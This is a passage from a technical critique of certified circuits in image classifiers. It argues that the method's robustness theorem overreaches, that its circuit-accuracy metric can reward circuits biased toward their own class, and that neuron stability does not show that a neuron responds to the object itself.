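So far, the derivation shows only that if a neuron is in, the rule still selects it on more than half of the subsets after $r$ edits. Anani and colleagues claim more. In their theorem, a neuron whose three-valued decision is in or out on the original dataset keeps that decision on every dataset within the radius. They also promise in their introduction that the certified circuit as a whole remains unchanged.

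Their proof doesn't establish this. In the appendix, they apply the result of Huang and colleagues to conclude that the majority decision on the edited dataset is the same as before, and they treat this as the theorem's claim. But the decision "in" requires more than 95% of the votes, not just a majority.

With the default settings, the difference is large. One edit can lower a neuron's inclusion probability from 0.96 to 0.56. The neuron keeps its majority, but a rerun on the edited dataset would abstain on it, so it would leave the certified circuit. Another neuron's inclusion probability might rise from 0.64 to nearly 1, and that neuron would enter the circuit although the first run abstained on it.

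An artificial rule shows that such a fall can happen. Suppose the rule selects a certain neuron unless the images it is given include one particular photograph of a fire engine. The original dataset doesn't contain that photograph, so the neuron's inclusion probability is 1 and the method includes it. If we replace a crocodile photograph with the fire engine, 60% of the new subsets still lack the fire engine, so the inclusion probability falls to 0.6 and the method abstains. The theorem is supposed to hold for every selection rule, so this case refutes it for a radius of 1.

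The theorem in an earlier version of the paper covers datasets fewer than $r$ edits away. At $r = 1$, this allows no edits, so the theorem is trivially true. The later description of the algorithm covers up to $r$ edits, as the derivation does. Even with the narrower wording, the theorem still fails at larger radii. With $p = 0.99$ and 1,000 photographs, inserting 58 copies of the fire engine would lower the neuron's inclusion probability from 1 to 0.56.

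The mistake is older than certified circuits. Fischer and colleagues also claim that a pixel's thresholded label stays the same under any sufficiently small change to the image. Their proof relies on an earlier theorem, which guarantees only that the most likely label stays ahead of the others. A pixel just above the threshold could therefore fall below it while keeping the same most likely label. *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (2025), by several of the researchers behind certified circuits, repeats the claim. The majority guarantee is sound in all of these cases.

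Two thresholds give a correct guarantee for circuits. After one edit at the default settings, every neuron that was above 0.95 is still above 0.55. A rerun that accepted neurons above 0.55 would therefore keep all of them, though it could also add others. Keeping the original neurons above 0.95 would require $p$ above 0.95, and so a much larger dataset. With 1,000 photographs and $p = 0.99$, for example, every neuron above 0.96 stays above 0.95 after one edit.

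At $p = 0.6$, the bound also rules out a direct reversal from "in" to "out" for up to four edits. Such a reversal would require the inclusion probability to fall from above 0.95 to below 0.05, and four edits can lower it by at most 0.87. With two to four edits, a neuron that was "in" may lose its majority, but its three-valued decision can change only to an abstention.

The bound describes the worst case, so it doesn't show how often ordinary edits cause abstentions. In the example with 50 crocodiles, replacing one bird photograph lowered the bird neuron's inclusion probability by 15 percentage points, far less than the possible 40. An auditor can measure such effects from the table of scores by removing each of the 50 photographs in turn and repeating the vote. All 50 repeats would take little more than a minute at the reported speed. They would show whether removing any one photograph changes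 a three-valued decision, but they can't cover every photograph that someone might add.

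## What the stable circuits contain and how well they classify

The vote changes which neurons are in a class circuit. Anani and colleagues looked at what the kept and dropped neurons respond to, and measured how well the new circuits classify.

### Teeth and watch faces

For "African crocodile", ordinary top-K selection includes both the teeth neuron and the bird neuron, while the vote keeps the teeth neuron and abstains on the bird neuron. For "digital watch", the vote keeps neurons that respond to watch faces and dials and drops those that respond to hands and wrists.

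The circuits also classify their class better without the dropped neurons. Anani and colleagues measure this by circuit accuracy, the share of a class's photographs that the network still classifies correctly when all neurons outside the circuit are set to zero. For "digital watch", circuit accuracy rises by 26% and the circuit is 34% smaller. An earlier version of the paper reports 94% accuracy for the stable crocodile circuit, which is 62% higher than the ordinary circuit's. With 50 photographs, that is 47 correct answers compared with 29.

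Anani and colleagues show pictures for many more neurons, sorted into those the vote kept, those it rejected and those it abstained on. They don't count how many neurons in each group are semantic, so the pictures illustrate their claim but can't show how often it holds. Most of their quantitative evidence is about accuracy.

### Accuracy on 100 classes

The main experiment uses ResNet-101 and 100 randomly chosen ImageNet classes. Anani and colleagues find each class's circuit from ImageNet photographs, then test it on those photographs and on four other collections. OOD-CV has photographs of familiar objects in unusual surroundings. ImageNet-A has photographs that classifiers mislabel, and the part of ImageNet-C used here has blurred photographs. ImageNet-O has photographs of objects that belong to none of ImageNet's 1,000 classes.

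The table gives the results for circuits selected by relevance score. The sizes are shares of the network's neurons.

| Test images | Full network | Ordinary circuit | Its size | Certified circuit | Its size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 78% | 83% | 70% | 95% | 34% |
| ImageNet-A | 7% | 60% | 40% | 94% | 34% |
| OOD-CV | 20% | 73% | 40% | 93% | 27% |
| ImageNet-C | 57% | 72% | 70% | 92% | 42% |
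| ImageNet-O | 81% | 93% | 70% | 98% | 42% |

On ImageNet, the certified circuits contain about 1,300 of the 3,840 neurons, and the ordinary circuits contain about 2,700. The stated uncertainty is at most three percentage points except on OOD-CV, where it reaches 11 points for the ordinary circuits. The certified circuits' lead over the ordinary ones is statistically significant on all five collections.

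The paper gives its gains as relative percentages, so the rise in accuracy from 60% to 94% on ImageNet-A, which is 34 percentage points, counts as a 56% gain. In their final abstract, Anani and colleagues report up to 56% higher accuracy and up to 80% fewer components, while the February 2026 version gave 91% and 45%. The 91% gain came from circuits selected by activation, which started from a much lower accuracy. On ResNet-101 the circuits shrink by at most 52%, so the 80% must come from another model.

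Very small circuits lack neurons that the class needs, so accuracy climbs as the circuit grows, reaches a peak, and then falls towards that of the full network. Anani and colleagues attribute the fall to neurons for competing classes or spurious features, which enter the larger circuits. The certified circuits reach a higher peak at a smaller size, and Anani and colleagues conclude that the unstable neurons are harmful as well as unnecessary.

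Averaging over subsets explains only part of the gain. A simple majority vote produced more accurate circuits than ordinary selection, but the 95% threshold did much better than the majority vote on all five collections. The rest of the gain comes from leaving out neurons with split votes, which Anani and colleagues consider the most likely to be spurious.

However, the threshold also changes how the circuit is spread over the network. Ordinary selection keeps the same share of every block, while the vote can keep most of the selected neurons in a block where scores hardly vary between photographs and few in a block where they vary a lot. If the network works better with more early neurons and fewer late ones, for example, the certified circuit would gain for that reason alone. To separate this effect from that of choosing stable neurons, one could build an ordinary circuit with as many neurons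 in each block as the certified one has.

### Smaller gains with other scores and models

The other two scores produced much smaller gains. With the activation score, certification raised accuracy from 80% to 82% on ImageNet, from 20% to 36% on ImageNet-A and from 36% to 54% on OOD-CV. With the rank score, it raised accuracy from 81% to 82% on ImageNet and from 24% to 28% on ImageNet-A. The difference for rank on OOD-CV, 44% against 46%, was not significant.

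Rank circuits also shrank less than activation circuits. On ImageNet, the best activation circuits went from 70% of the neurons to 50%, and the best rank circuits from 70% to 59%. On ImageNet-A, the rank circuits hardly shrank. Anani and colleagues suggest that this is because rank scores are more evenly spread, so fewer neurons are clearly unstable.

On the vision transformer ViT-B/16, the peak accuracies of certified and ordinary circuits differ by at most about two percentage points, and both kinds peak at a small size. The largest gains are again on ImageNet-A and OOD-CV, where the certified circuits are also substantially smaller. Anani and colleagues take this as confirmation that the method remains effective on transformers. It seems to do no harm, but it doesn't produce the large accuracy gains found on ResNet-101. Either ordinary selection already leaves out most of the harmful neurons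 in the transformer, or those gains depend on something particular to the ResNet experiments.

In the language model GPT-2 small, the circuits consist of connections, and the ordinary circuits come from EAP-IG, the gradient-based method that Méloux and colleagues also used. Both kinds of circuit reach 100% accuracy on the task about who receives an object and the task about completing a range of years, but the certified circuits are between a tenth and half the size of the ordinary ones. Accuracy improved only in a harder version of the first task, where extra questions and answers interrupt the prompt. The certified circuit reached 91% on that version, and the ordinary one reached 85%.

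### Why a circuit can beat the full network

Surprisingly, a third of ResNet-101's neurons can classify 94% of the ImageNet-A photographs correctly, while the full network classifies 7% correctly. The definition of circuit accuracy may explain much of this difference. Anani and colleagues test each circuit only on photographs of its own class, so an "African crocodile" circuit that labelled every photograph "African crocodile" would score 100%.

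Selecting neurons by relevance pushes circuits in this direction because it keeps the neurons that raise the crocodile score most. Setting the others to zero removes evidence against a crocodile, along with much of the evidence for other classes.

An invented network with three final neurons and two classes shows the effect. The weights are:

| Neuron | Weight for "crocodile" | Weight for "otter" |
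|---|---|---|
| scales | 2 | −1 |
| water | 1 | 1 |
| fur | −1 | 2 |

The fur neuron lowers the crocodile score, so a two-neuron crocodile circuit contains the scales and water neurons. In a blurred photograph of a crocodile whose wet skin looks a little like fur, the activations are 0.5 for scales, 1 for water and 0.8 for fur. In a clear photograph of an otter, they are 0.2, 1 and 1.5.

| Photograph | Neurons used | Crocodile score | Otter score | Answer |
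|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blurred crocodile | all three | 1.2 | 2.1 | otter |
| Blurred crocodile | circuit only | 2.0 | 0.5 | crocodile |
| Otter | all three | −0.1 | 3.8 | otter |
| Otter | circuit only | 1.4 | 0.8 | crocodile |

The circuit corrects the full network's mistake on the crocodile, but it also labels the otter "crocodile". Circuit accuracy reflects the correction but not the new mistake.

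The activation and rank scores don't use the class weights, so they may well keep the fur neuron. This would explain why circuits selected by these scores improve so much less on the full network.

The vote may strengthen the effect, because a neuron that raises the crocodile score by a similar amount on nearly every crocodile photograph will be above the cutoff on nearly every subset. Some of these neurons respond to crocodiles, but others may respond to almost any photograph, and including one of those is much like adding a constant to the crocodile score.

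The version of February 2026 contains a partial check. Anani and colleagues also ran each circuit on photographs of other classes and measured how often it still gave them their correct labels. The results on ImageNet were:

| Network or circuit | Accuracy on its own class | Accuracy on other classes | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full network | 81% | 83% | 100% |
| Ordinary, relevance | 86% | 67% | 70% |
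| Certified, relevance | 96% | 1% | 34% |
| Ordinary, activation | 83% | 77% | 80% |
| Certified, activation | 84% | 65% | 61% |
| Ordinary, rank | 49% | 45% | 80% |
| Certified, rank | 83% | 79% | 69% |

Anani and colleagues counted low accuracy on other classes as a merit, because a crocodile circuit shouldn't contain what the network needs to recognise otters. But a circuit that labelled every image "crocodile" would score 100% on its own class and 0% on the others. The certified relevance circuits come very close to this, with 96% and 1%, or 94% and 0% on the blurred photographs. The circuits that can still recognise other classes are hardly better than the full network on their own class.

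The 1% doesn't prove that the circuits give the same answer every time. A crocodile circuit might label an otter "alligator" or "toaster", in which case the answer "crocodile" would still be informative. Checking this would require measuring the false positive rate, which is how often the circuit answers "crocodile" for photographs of other classes. The ICML version gives no results for such photographs.

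The AUC that Neuhaus and colleagues used for spurious cues would also help. Here it would be the chance that the circuit's crocodile score is higher for a random crocodile photograph than for a random photograph of something else. Adding a constant to every crocodile score raises circuit accuracy but doesn't change the AUC.

The published experiments classify each photograph with the circuit for its true label, so choosing the circuit requires knowing the correct label in advance. A more demanding test would run all 100 circuits on each photograph and check whether the circuit for the true label responds most strongly.

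The language experiments are partly protected from this problem. In the task about who receives an object, the correct name changes from prompt to prompt, so a constant answer would often be wrong. In the basic version of that task, certification made the circuits smaller but no more accurate. The years task is less protected, because a circuit could complete every range with 99 and usually be right.

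### Whether unstable neurons do harm

Anani and colleagues may still be right that unstable neurons do harm. A bird neuron raises the scores of ImageNet's many bird classes, so a crocodile circuit that contains it may misclassify a crocodile surrounded by birds as a bird. Removing the neuron would prevent the error. Such harm is consistent with the fall in accuracy as circuits grow beyond their most accurate size.

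But a semantic neuron can also lower a circuit's accuracy. A neuron for reptile scales raises the scores of alligators and lizards, so removing it could make a crocodile circuit more accurate on crocodiles. A gain in circuit accuracy shows that the removed neurons favoured other classes more than the circuit's own, but the circuit's class may still have the features those neurons respond to.

A certified circuit that beats the ordinary one on both its own class and other classes would be better evidence. In the February results, the certified rank circuits did this by more than 30 percentage points on both, with fewer neurons. But the ICML version revised the ordinary rank circuits' accuracy on their own class to 81%, and the certified ones now lead by only one point there.

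### The test photographs

On ImageNet, Anani and colleagues use the same 50 photographs per class to select the circuits and to test them. This gives both ordinary and certified circuits an advantage over the full network, whose training didn't include these photographs, but it doesn't obviously favour either kind of circuit over the other. Selecting each circuit from 25 photographs and testing it on the other 25 would remove the advantage.

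The test on ImageNet-C is not fully independent either, because it uses blurred copies of ImageNet validation photographs that may have helped to select the circuits. But the certified circuits keep a large lead over ordinary circuits on ImageNet-A and OOD-CV, which contain different photographs. Reuse of the photographs therefore can't be the main reason for the lead.

Anani and colleagues also report the most accurate circuit size for each collection separately. An auditor would have to choose a size before knowing how well each one does on new photographs. This may matter less for certified circuits, whose best sizes range from 27% to 42% of the neurons, than for ordinary relevance circuits, whose best sizes range from 40% to 70%. Choosing the size on ImageNet and keeping it for the other four collections would give a more realistic comparison.

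The results on ImageNet-O are the hardest to interpret. None of its objects belongs to an ImageNet class, so every label the network can give is wrong. Yet the full network scores 81%, and Anani and colleagues don't explain what they count as correct. ImageNet-O consists of pictures that classifiers confidently assign to some ImageNet class, so the "correct" answer may be that mistaken label. If so, the certified circuits, which score 98%, make the same mistake more often than the full network does. That would be a reason to suspect that the circuits predict their own class too readily.

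### Circuits from different photographs

Anani and colleagues also compared circuits by overlap instead of accuracy. They selected a new circuit for each class from each of the four other collections and measured its overlap with the ImageNet circuit for that class. Certified circuits typically overlapped more than ordinary ones, and their overlap varied less from class to class. ImageNet-O was the exception, with large variation for both kinds of circuit.

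The result on OOD-CV is the most useful for telling semantic neurons from spurious ones, because its surroundings differ from those in ImageNet. A neuron that the vote selects in both collections is less likely to depend on one particular background. But two circuits may overlap because both contain neurons that are active on almost any photograph. Comparing the crocodile circuit with circuits for other classes would show how much of the overlap is specific to crocodiles. Anani and colleagues made each comparison at the size where certification had raised accuracy most, so the result may not hold at other sizes.

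The high overlap between repeated runs on the same photographs is weaker evidence, because ordinary selection has no random step, so its circuits would overlap perfectly in the same test.

All the accuracies for image classifiers so far are for a certified radius of 1, but Anani and colleagues also tested larger radii. With 50 photographs per class, the circuits became noticeably less accurate at radii of 11 and 59. With K fixed at 0.6, accuracy fell sharply once the radius passed about 3. With 100 photographs, accuracy stayed close to that of the ordinary circuits up to a radius of 5, and with 500 it was stable up to 11, the largest radius in that experiment.

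With the best K chosen for each radius, accuracy fell less as the radius grew, and the best circuits became smaller. With 1,000 photographs per class, even the circuits with a radius of 59 were more accurate than ordinary ones on all five collections. Larger radii therefore don't have to reduce accuracy with enough photographs. But the measure is still circuit accuracy, so more photographs don't rule out that the circuits favour their own class.

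### Certifying agreement with the network

Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, certify a different property. They take a circuit to be faithful if its outputs stay close to those of the full network, even when the input changes slightly. For a given image $x$, they require

$$\lVert f_C(z) - f(z) \rVert \le \delta \quad \text{for every } z \text{ with } \lVert z - x \rVert \le \epsilon$$

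Here $f$ is the full network, $f_C$ is the network restricted to the circuit, $\epsilon$ limits the change to the image, and $\delta$ is the largest difference allowed between the outputs.

To check a circuit, Hadad and colleagues place a copy of it beside the full network and give both the same input. A verification program then tries to prove that the outputs can't differ by more than $\delta$ for any permitted input. The search for a circuit starts with the full network and removes one part at a time, as long as the proof still succeeds.

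On a small network for CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten classes, the certified circuits averaged 19 filters, and all of them stayed within the limit for every permitted input. When the same search checked only sampled inputs, its circuits averaged 16 filters, and only 46.5% of them stayed within the limit for every permitted input. On three other small networks, between 9.5% and 27.6% of the circuits from the sampled search stayed within it.

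The proofs are slow. Finding a certified circuit for the CIFAR-10 network took about 50 minutes, while the sampled search took less than a second. Hadad and colleagues acknowledge that verification programs can't yet handle the largest models. The vote over random subsets is far faster, but it doesn't guarantee that the circuit's outputs resemble the network's.

Hadad and colleagues also discuss the criticism that setting neurons to zero may give later layers values they never received during training, so the network's behaviour may partly be a reaction to the zeros. In one experiment, they selected circuits with the other parts set to zero and then let those parts take any of the values that slightly altered images could produce. Depending on the network, only 38% to 58% of the circuits stayed within the limit. When they used average values instead of zeros during selection, 33% to 63% did.

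Circuit accuracy on ResNet-101 may be sensitive to the same choice, because the test zeroes about two-thirds of the neurons. Repeating the test with activations from other photographs in place of the zeros would show how much the results depend on zeroing.

The two standards also differ in how they treat a circuit that outperforms its network. The full network always matches its own output, and Hadad and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, adding parts to a faithful circuit can't make it unfaithful. Circuit accuracy, however, falls when a circuit grows past its best size.

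On ImageNet-A, the certified circuits classify 94% of the photographs correctly and the full ResNet-101 classifies 7% correctly, so on average they must give different answers on at least 87%. The circuits may show which neurons could support the correct label, but they can't explain how ResNet-101 reaches its wrong answers on these photographs.

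## When stability and meaning come apart

Anani and colleagues say that the neurons kept by the vote respond to the features that define the class, and that neurons with split votes are the most likely to be spurious. The teeth and bird neurons fit this account, but two differences between them could each explain the result. Teeth are part of a crocodile, unlike birds, and they are visible in most of the photographs, while birds are visible in only a few.

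### Four neurons under the same vote

To separate the two explanations, we need a common background cue and a rarely visible part of the object. We can include both in the constructed example with 50 crocodile photographs and a cutoff of 0.4. Suppose a water neuron scores 1 on 45 photographs and 0 on the other five, and a neuron for the inside of an open mouth scores 5 on five photographs and 0 on the other 45.

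| Neuron | Part of the crocodile? | Scores above zero | Average | Inclusion probability | Vote | Fits the inference? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teeth | yes | 1 on 40 photographs | 0.8 | above 0.9999 | in | yes |
| Birds | no | 5 on 5 photographs | 0.5 | 0.64 | abstain | yes |
| Water | no | 1 on 45 photographs | 0.9 | above 0.9999 | in | no |
| Inside of the mouth | yes | 5 on 5 photographs | 0.5 | 0.64 | abstain | no |

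The water neuron misses the cutoff on fewer than one subset in ten million, so it is even more stable than the teeth neuron. Someone would have to replace 25 photographs of water with dry ones to remove it from the ordinary circuit, while removing the teeth neuron would take 20 replacements.

The mouth neuron has the same scores as the bird neuron, but on different photographs. Because the vote uses only the scores, the two neurons have the same inclusion probability, and no threshold or deletion probability can keep one and drop the other. The certified circuit leaves out the mouth neuron, even though it may be some of the best evidence the network has when a crocodile opens its mouth.

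### What the vote measures

The result depends mainly on two properties of a neuron, its average score $\mu_j$ over the concept dataset and the standard deviation $\sigma_j$ of its scores from photograph to photograph. With $n$ photographs and deletion probability $p$, the average over a random subset varies around $\mu_j$ with a standard deviation of about $\sigma_j\sqrt{p/((1-p)n)}$. If the cutoff $c$ stays nearly constant, a normal approximation gives the inclusion probability:

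$$q_j \approx \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_j - c}{\sigma_j}\sqrt{\frac{(1-p)\,n}{p}}\right)$$

Here $\Phi(z)$ is the chance that a standard normal variable is below $z$. With 50 photographs and $p = 0.6$, the inclusion probability exceeds 0.95 when the neuron's average is at least 0.285 standard deviations above the cutoff. This distance is 1.67 standard deviations for water, 1 for teeth, and 0.07 for both birds and the open mouth. For the last two, the formula gives 0.65, close to the exact value of 0.64.

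The vote therefore measures how evenly a neuron's contribution is spread over the images and how far the average contribution is from the cutoff. The formula does not depend on whether the pattern belongs to the crocodile.

The same holds for the neurons that the vote rejects outright. Anani and colleagues observe that these neurons rarely fire on the concept dataset. For the crocodile class, the vote would reject a neuron that detects piano keys because it is inactive on the 50 crocodile photographs. It would also reject a neuron that detects a part of the crocodile if none of the photographs showed that part.

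The formula also shows that the same neuron can be stable or unstable depending on the settings. With 2,000 photographs instead of 50 and the same share of birds, the rule would select the bird neuron on about 99% of the subsets, and the vote would keep it. With 1,000 photographs and a deletion probability of 0.99, the rule would select it on about 56%, and the vote would abstain. In the experiments, larger concept datasets reduced abstention. But at a fixed deletion probability, adding photographs also makes the certified circuit more like the ordinary one, including its rare background cues.

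### Common cues in ImageNet

Real classifiers use cues like the water in the example. The spurious neurons in Salient ImageNet came from the five neurons with the highest average contribution to each class. Top-K selection by relevance ranks the final neurons by the same average and keeps hundreds of them, so a neuron in the top five is far above the cutoff. Many of these spurious neurons should therefore pass the vote.

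This is an inference, since nobody has published inclusion probabilities for these neurons. A neuron in the top five could still fail if nearly all of its contribution came from a few photographs, but that seems uncommon. When Singla and colleagues extended the labels to all classes, they looked at the 260 training images that most activated each neuron, about a fifth of a class. For 87% of the spurious neurons, most workers saw the same feature at the top and the bottom of that list. A cue in a fifth of the photographs would appear in about ten of 50. Only 0.6% of random subsets would contain none of those ten, so a neuron with high enough scores could easily pass.

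The clearest cases are "space bar", "miniskirt" and "seatbelt", for which workers judged all five neurons spurious. A vote on that network would probably keep most of these neurons. The neurons that contribute most in the last block of a certified "seatbelt" circuit would then respond to something other than seatbelts.

Some cues are common in more than one class. Singla and Feizi found that the titi, a monkey, and the junco, a small bird, share tree branches as a spurious feature, and that "plate" and "ice cream" share food. A neuron for branches could be stable in both animals' circuits. An auditor who noticed it in the circuits of such different animals would have reason to doubt that it responds to either one, though two animals can also share a real part, such as eyes.

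### A cue in 15% of the photographs

The hummingbird feeder is a harder case. Neuhaus and colleagues found it in about 15% of the training photographs of hummingbirds. In a concept dataset of 50 photographs, that would be seven or eight.

Suppose a neuron responds equally to eight feeders and to nothing else. It enters the ordinary circuit if its score on those photographs is more than 6.25 times the cutoff. To reach an inclusion probability of 0.95, it needs a score of more than 19 times the cutoff, because many subsets contain only one or two of the eight. The statistical test requires 982 of 1,000 votes, but 1.7% of the subsets contain none of the feeders, so even a neuron with an unlimited score would pass in only about two runs out of three. With seven feeders, it would pass in about 3% of runs.

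But another 15% of the photographs show part of a feeder. If the neuron responds equally to those, it fires on 15 of 50 photographs, and a score of about six times the cutoff is enough for the vote to keep it. So whether the vote keeps a feeder neuron may depend on how the neuron responds to partly visible feeders.

The feeder is a harmful feature, so an auditor would want to find its neuron. If the vote abstains on that neuron, the certified circuit does not show it. The auditor would also have to check the list of abstentions, where it would appear along with neurons for rarely visible parts of the bird.

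### Near-duplicate neurons

Some semantic neurons fail the vote even though their pattern is visible in almost every photograph. Suppose two neurons respond to a crocodile's scales, the first slightly more to those on the back and the second to those on the tail, and only one can take the last place in a layer. Their average scores are 0.41 and 0.40, and the difference between their scores has a standard deviation of 0.1 across photographs. By the normal approximation, the first neuron gets the place on about 72% of the subsets and the second on 28%.

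The vote abstains on both neurons for scales, so the certified circuit contains neither, even though every one of the 1,000 circuits contains at least one. The problem gets worse with more duplicates. If ten similar neurons share five places equally, each has an inclusion probability of 0.5, and the certified circuit omits all ten.

This happens only near the cutoff, and only if neither neuron always scores higher than the other. If one did, it would be selected every time. Three of the neurons for "badger" in Singla and Feizi's network share the same top images, but they are among the five largest contributors, so the vote could select all three.

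Meinshausen and Bühlmann (2008), in *Stability Selection*, suggest a remedy for a related statistical method, which is to count how often the method selects at least one member of a group of related variables. With this count, the two neurons for scales would get 1,000 votes out of 1,000 as a group. The analyst would first have to decide which neurons belong together, for example by comparing their activations on many photographs. Grouping would help two neurons for water just as much as two neurons for scales, so it would make the circuit more complete but not more semantic.

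### Stability selection in statistics

Meinshausen and Bühlmann describe the best-known method for choosing variables by repeated subsampling. It draws many random halves of the data, runs a selection method on each half, and keeps the variables selected in at least a fraction $t$ of the halves. A typical task is to find which of several thousand genes affect a bacterium's vitamin production, using about a hundred samples.

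They prove a bound on the expected number $V$ of falsely selected variables:

$$E(V) \le \frac{1}{2t-1}\cdot\frac{s^2}{N}$$

$N$ is the number of variables and $s$ is the average number that the rule selects on half of the data. The bound is useful when the rule selects few variables out of many. With $t = 0.9$ and 1,000 variables, a rule that selects 28 of them on each half should lead to at most one false selection on average.

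The same formula would give only a weak guarantee for class circuits. Top-K selection with K at 0.4 picks 1,536 of 3,840 neurons. With a threshold of 0.95, the bound would be 683 false selections, even if deleting 60% of the images were equivalent to sampling half of them.

The bound also assumes that the selections of the irrelevant variables are exchangeable, meaning roughly that swapping any two of these variables would not change how the rule treats them. Meinshausen and Bühlmann concede that this assumption is stronger than one would wish. Background cues clearly violate it, because a water neuron is much more likely to enter a crocodile circuit than a piano-key neuron is.

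Shah and Samworth (2011), in *Variable selection with error control*, removed this assumption by changing what the bound covers. They split the data at random into two halves that share no samples, and repeat this many times. Let $q$ be the chance that the rule selects a variable on a fresh sample of that size from the same source. Because the two halves are independent, the chance that it selects the variable on both is $q^2$. A variable selected on at least a share $t$ of all halves must be selected on both halves in at least a share $2t-1$ of the splits. The chance of this is therefore at most

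$$\frac{q^2}{2t-1}$$

With $t = 0.95$, a variable that the rule selects by luck 5% of the time has at most a 0.3% chance of passing. For a variable with $q = 0.99$, the expression is greater than 1, so the bound does not limit its chance of passing.

This is why resampling helps expose accidental correlations. If birds are rare around crocodiles but happen to appear in a few photographs in one half, they probably won't be as common in the other. But if water surrounds crocodiles in 90% of all the photographs, it will appear in nearly the same proportion of each half, and drawing more subsets will only estimate that proportion more precisely. To expose a bias common to the whole source, a researcher needs images from another source or changes to the existing images, which is why other methods compare selections across environments.

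Shah and Samworth argue that defining "signal" and "noise" variables precisely doesn't help to explain what stability selection does. One can only hope that it keeps the variables with a high selection probability and avoids those with a low one. To conclude that the variables it keeps are relevant, one has to assume that selection probability reflects relevance, as *Extensions of stability selection using subsamples of observations and covariates* (2014) does openly. *Cluster Stability Selection* (2022) similarly emphasises that success depends on the quality of the feature rankings.

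### When irrelevant variables are stable

An experiment with bacterial genes shows what stability selection does well. Meinshausen and Bühlmann took measurements of 4,088 genes in 115 samples and shuffled the values of all but six genes across the samples, so that the shuffled genes could be related to vitamin production only by chance. A model chosen by cross-validation, a standard method, included 14 shuffled genes. With stability selection, the first four genes to stand out were all unshuffled. But shuffling also broke any link between the shuffled genes and the other six, so the experiment doesn't test whether the method excludes an irrelevant feature that tends to appear with a relevant one, as water does with crocodiles.

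Nouraie, Zhu and Muller (2026), in *2D Stability Selection*, tested that harder case in a simulation with 100 samples and 1,000 variables. Five variables were relevant, and ten irrelevant ones were correlated with them. The Lasso, a form of regression that sets most coefficients to exactly zero, selected the ten irrelevant variables on 47% of the half-samples on average, and the four weaker relevant variables on 56%. A threshold low enough to keep the weaker relevant variables would hardly separate them from the irrelevant ones, and a threshold of 0.95 would drop both groups.

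That paper's remedy is to add random noise to the variables themselves, at increasing strengths, and favour those the Lasso keeps selecting. At a noise level of 0.5, the selection rate of the irrelevant variables fell to 9%. The rate for the weak relevant ones stayed between 54% and 62% up to a level of 0.4, but strong noise removed them too. On average, the noise acts as an extra penalty on large coefficients. In the simulation, a method with that penalty and no noise also excluded the irrelevant variables. Nouraie and colleagues warn that in other cases the noise can make the selection worse.

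This remedy doesn't work for top-K selection. The Lasso fits all the variables together, so changing the penalty can change which of two correlated variables it uses. Top-K selection scores each neuron separately, so if we added zero-mean noise to the scores, their long-run averages would stay the same, with the water neuron still above the teeth neuron.

A spurious neuron also differs from a false selection in the statistical sense, which is a selected variable with no effect on the outcome, like the ten irrelevant variables in the simulation. A water neuron with a positive weight for the crocodile class does raise the crocodile score, so selecting it is statistically correct, and a circuit without it would describe the classifier less accurately. The only error is to infer from the neuron's stability that it responds to crocodiles.

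### The evidence for the inference

The inference could still hold for most neurons if there were few common background cues and few rarely visible parts. Anani and colleagues present pictures of kept and dropped neurons as direct evidence for the inference, and say the dropped ones respond mostly to things that accompany the object.

They chose the classes and interpreted the pictures themselves, and they report no labelling by people unaware of the vote. The pictures may also favour their account because they show the most active neurons in each layer. A very active neuron that abstains probably has large scores on a few photographs, like the bird neuron. A neuron for scales that abstains because its steady, moderate score lies near the cutoff would be less likely to appear.

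The pictures of kept neurons also need a baseline. In the first version of Salient ImageNet, 86% of the leading neurons were semantic without any vote. If most neurons in a certified circuit respond to watch faces, that may only show that neurons with large contributions usually respond to the object. The vote adds information only if the share of semantic neurons is clearly higher among the kept neurons than among dropped neurons with similar average scores.

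Certified circuits do well in the unusual surroundings of OOD-CV, which is indirect evidence that they do not consist mostly of background neurons. But OOD-CV covers only six of the classes, and a circuit's accuracy can rise because it favours its own class. A more basic problem is that high accuracy shows only that a circuit has enough semantic neurons, not that it lacks spurious ones. A circuit with neurons for both teeth and water may recognise a crocodile on dry land from its teeth while the water neuron is inactive.

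The results on ViT-B/16 are weak evidence against the inference that unstable neurons are generally spurious and harmful. If they were, removing them should have raised accuracy on that model too, unless ordinary selection had already left most of them out.

Anani and colleagues also argue on theoretical grounds that a circuit that changes when someone edits the concept dataset can't be expected to transfer to new kinds of images. Even if this is true, it shows only that stability is necessary for transfer, not that it is sufficient. For a single neuron, stability isn't clearly necessary either, since the mouth neuron would respond to an open mouth in any collection, whatever the result of the vote. Their conclusion that certified circuits "provably reflect the concept rather than dataset-specific artifacts" goes well beyond their theorem, which covers only a limited number of edits. Their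 impact statement more accurately describes the guarantees as relative to a specific concept dataset.

### Comparing the vote with human labels

Anani and colleagues don't report the obvious test, which is to compare inclusion probabilities with independent human labels for the same neurons. The Salient ImageNet labels can't be applied to their circuits because those labels are for neurons in a different network, the adversarially trained ResNet-50.

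A first version would take little work if one ran the vote on that ResNet-50 instead, because workers have already labelled five neurons for each of its 1,000 classes. At the speed reported for the larger ResNet-101, the vote would take about 40 minutes, and it would show how many of the 630 spurious neurons pass. But the labels cover only the leading neurons, few of which are likely to be unstable. This version would therefore test whether the neurons that the vote keeps are semantic, but we would learn little about the ones it drops.

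The full version would need new labels for the standard ResNet-101. For each of the 100 classes, researchers could draw ten neurons that the vote keeps, ten that it rejects and ten on which it abstains, and ask workers to label them as in Salient ImageNet. The last block would be the best place to start, since many neurons in early blocks respond to patterns that belong to no particular object. Workers should see the neurons in random order, without the vote's decisions, and be able to answer that a neuron responds to several things or to nothing recognisable. Asking them to rate their confidence from 1 to 5, as Singla and Feizi did, would help to identify doubtful labels.

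The neurons would have to come from similar ranges of average relevance. Otherwise, a higher semantic share among the kept neurons might only reflect their larger contributions. The rejected neurons will mostly have low averages, so the main comparison would be between kept and abstained neurons. A suitable measure would be AUC, which here is the chance that a random semantic neuron has a higher inclusion probability than a random spurious one. An AUC of 0.5 would mean that the vote doesn't help tell them apart. Researchers should also calculate the AUC for average relevance alone, which requires no voting.

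Workers could also count how many of the 50 photographs show each neuron's pattern. Researchers could then sort the labelled neurons into the table's four cases and see how common the two exceptions are. They could also check whether inclusion probability still predicts the labels among patterns that appear in equally many photographs. It doesn't in the constructed example, because birds and open mouths each appear in five photographs and get the same share of the votes.

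## Methods that can catch a common background cue

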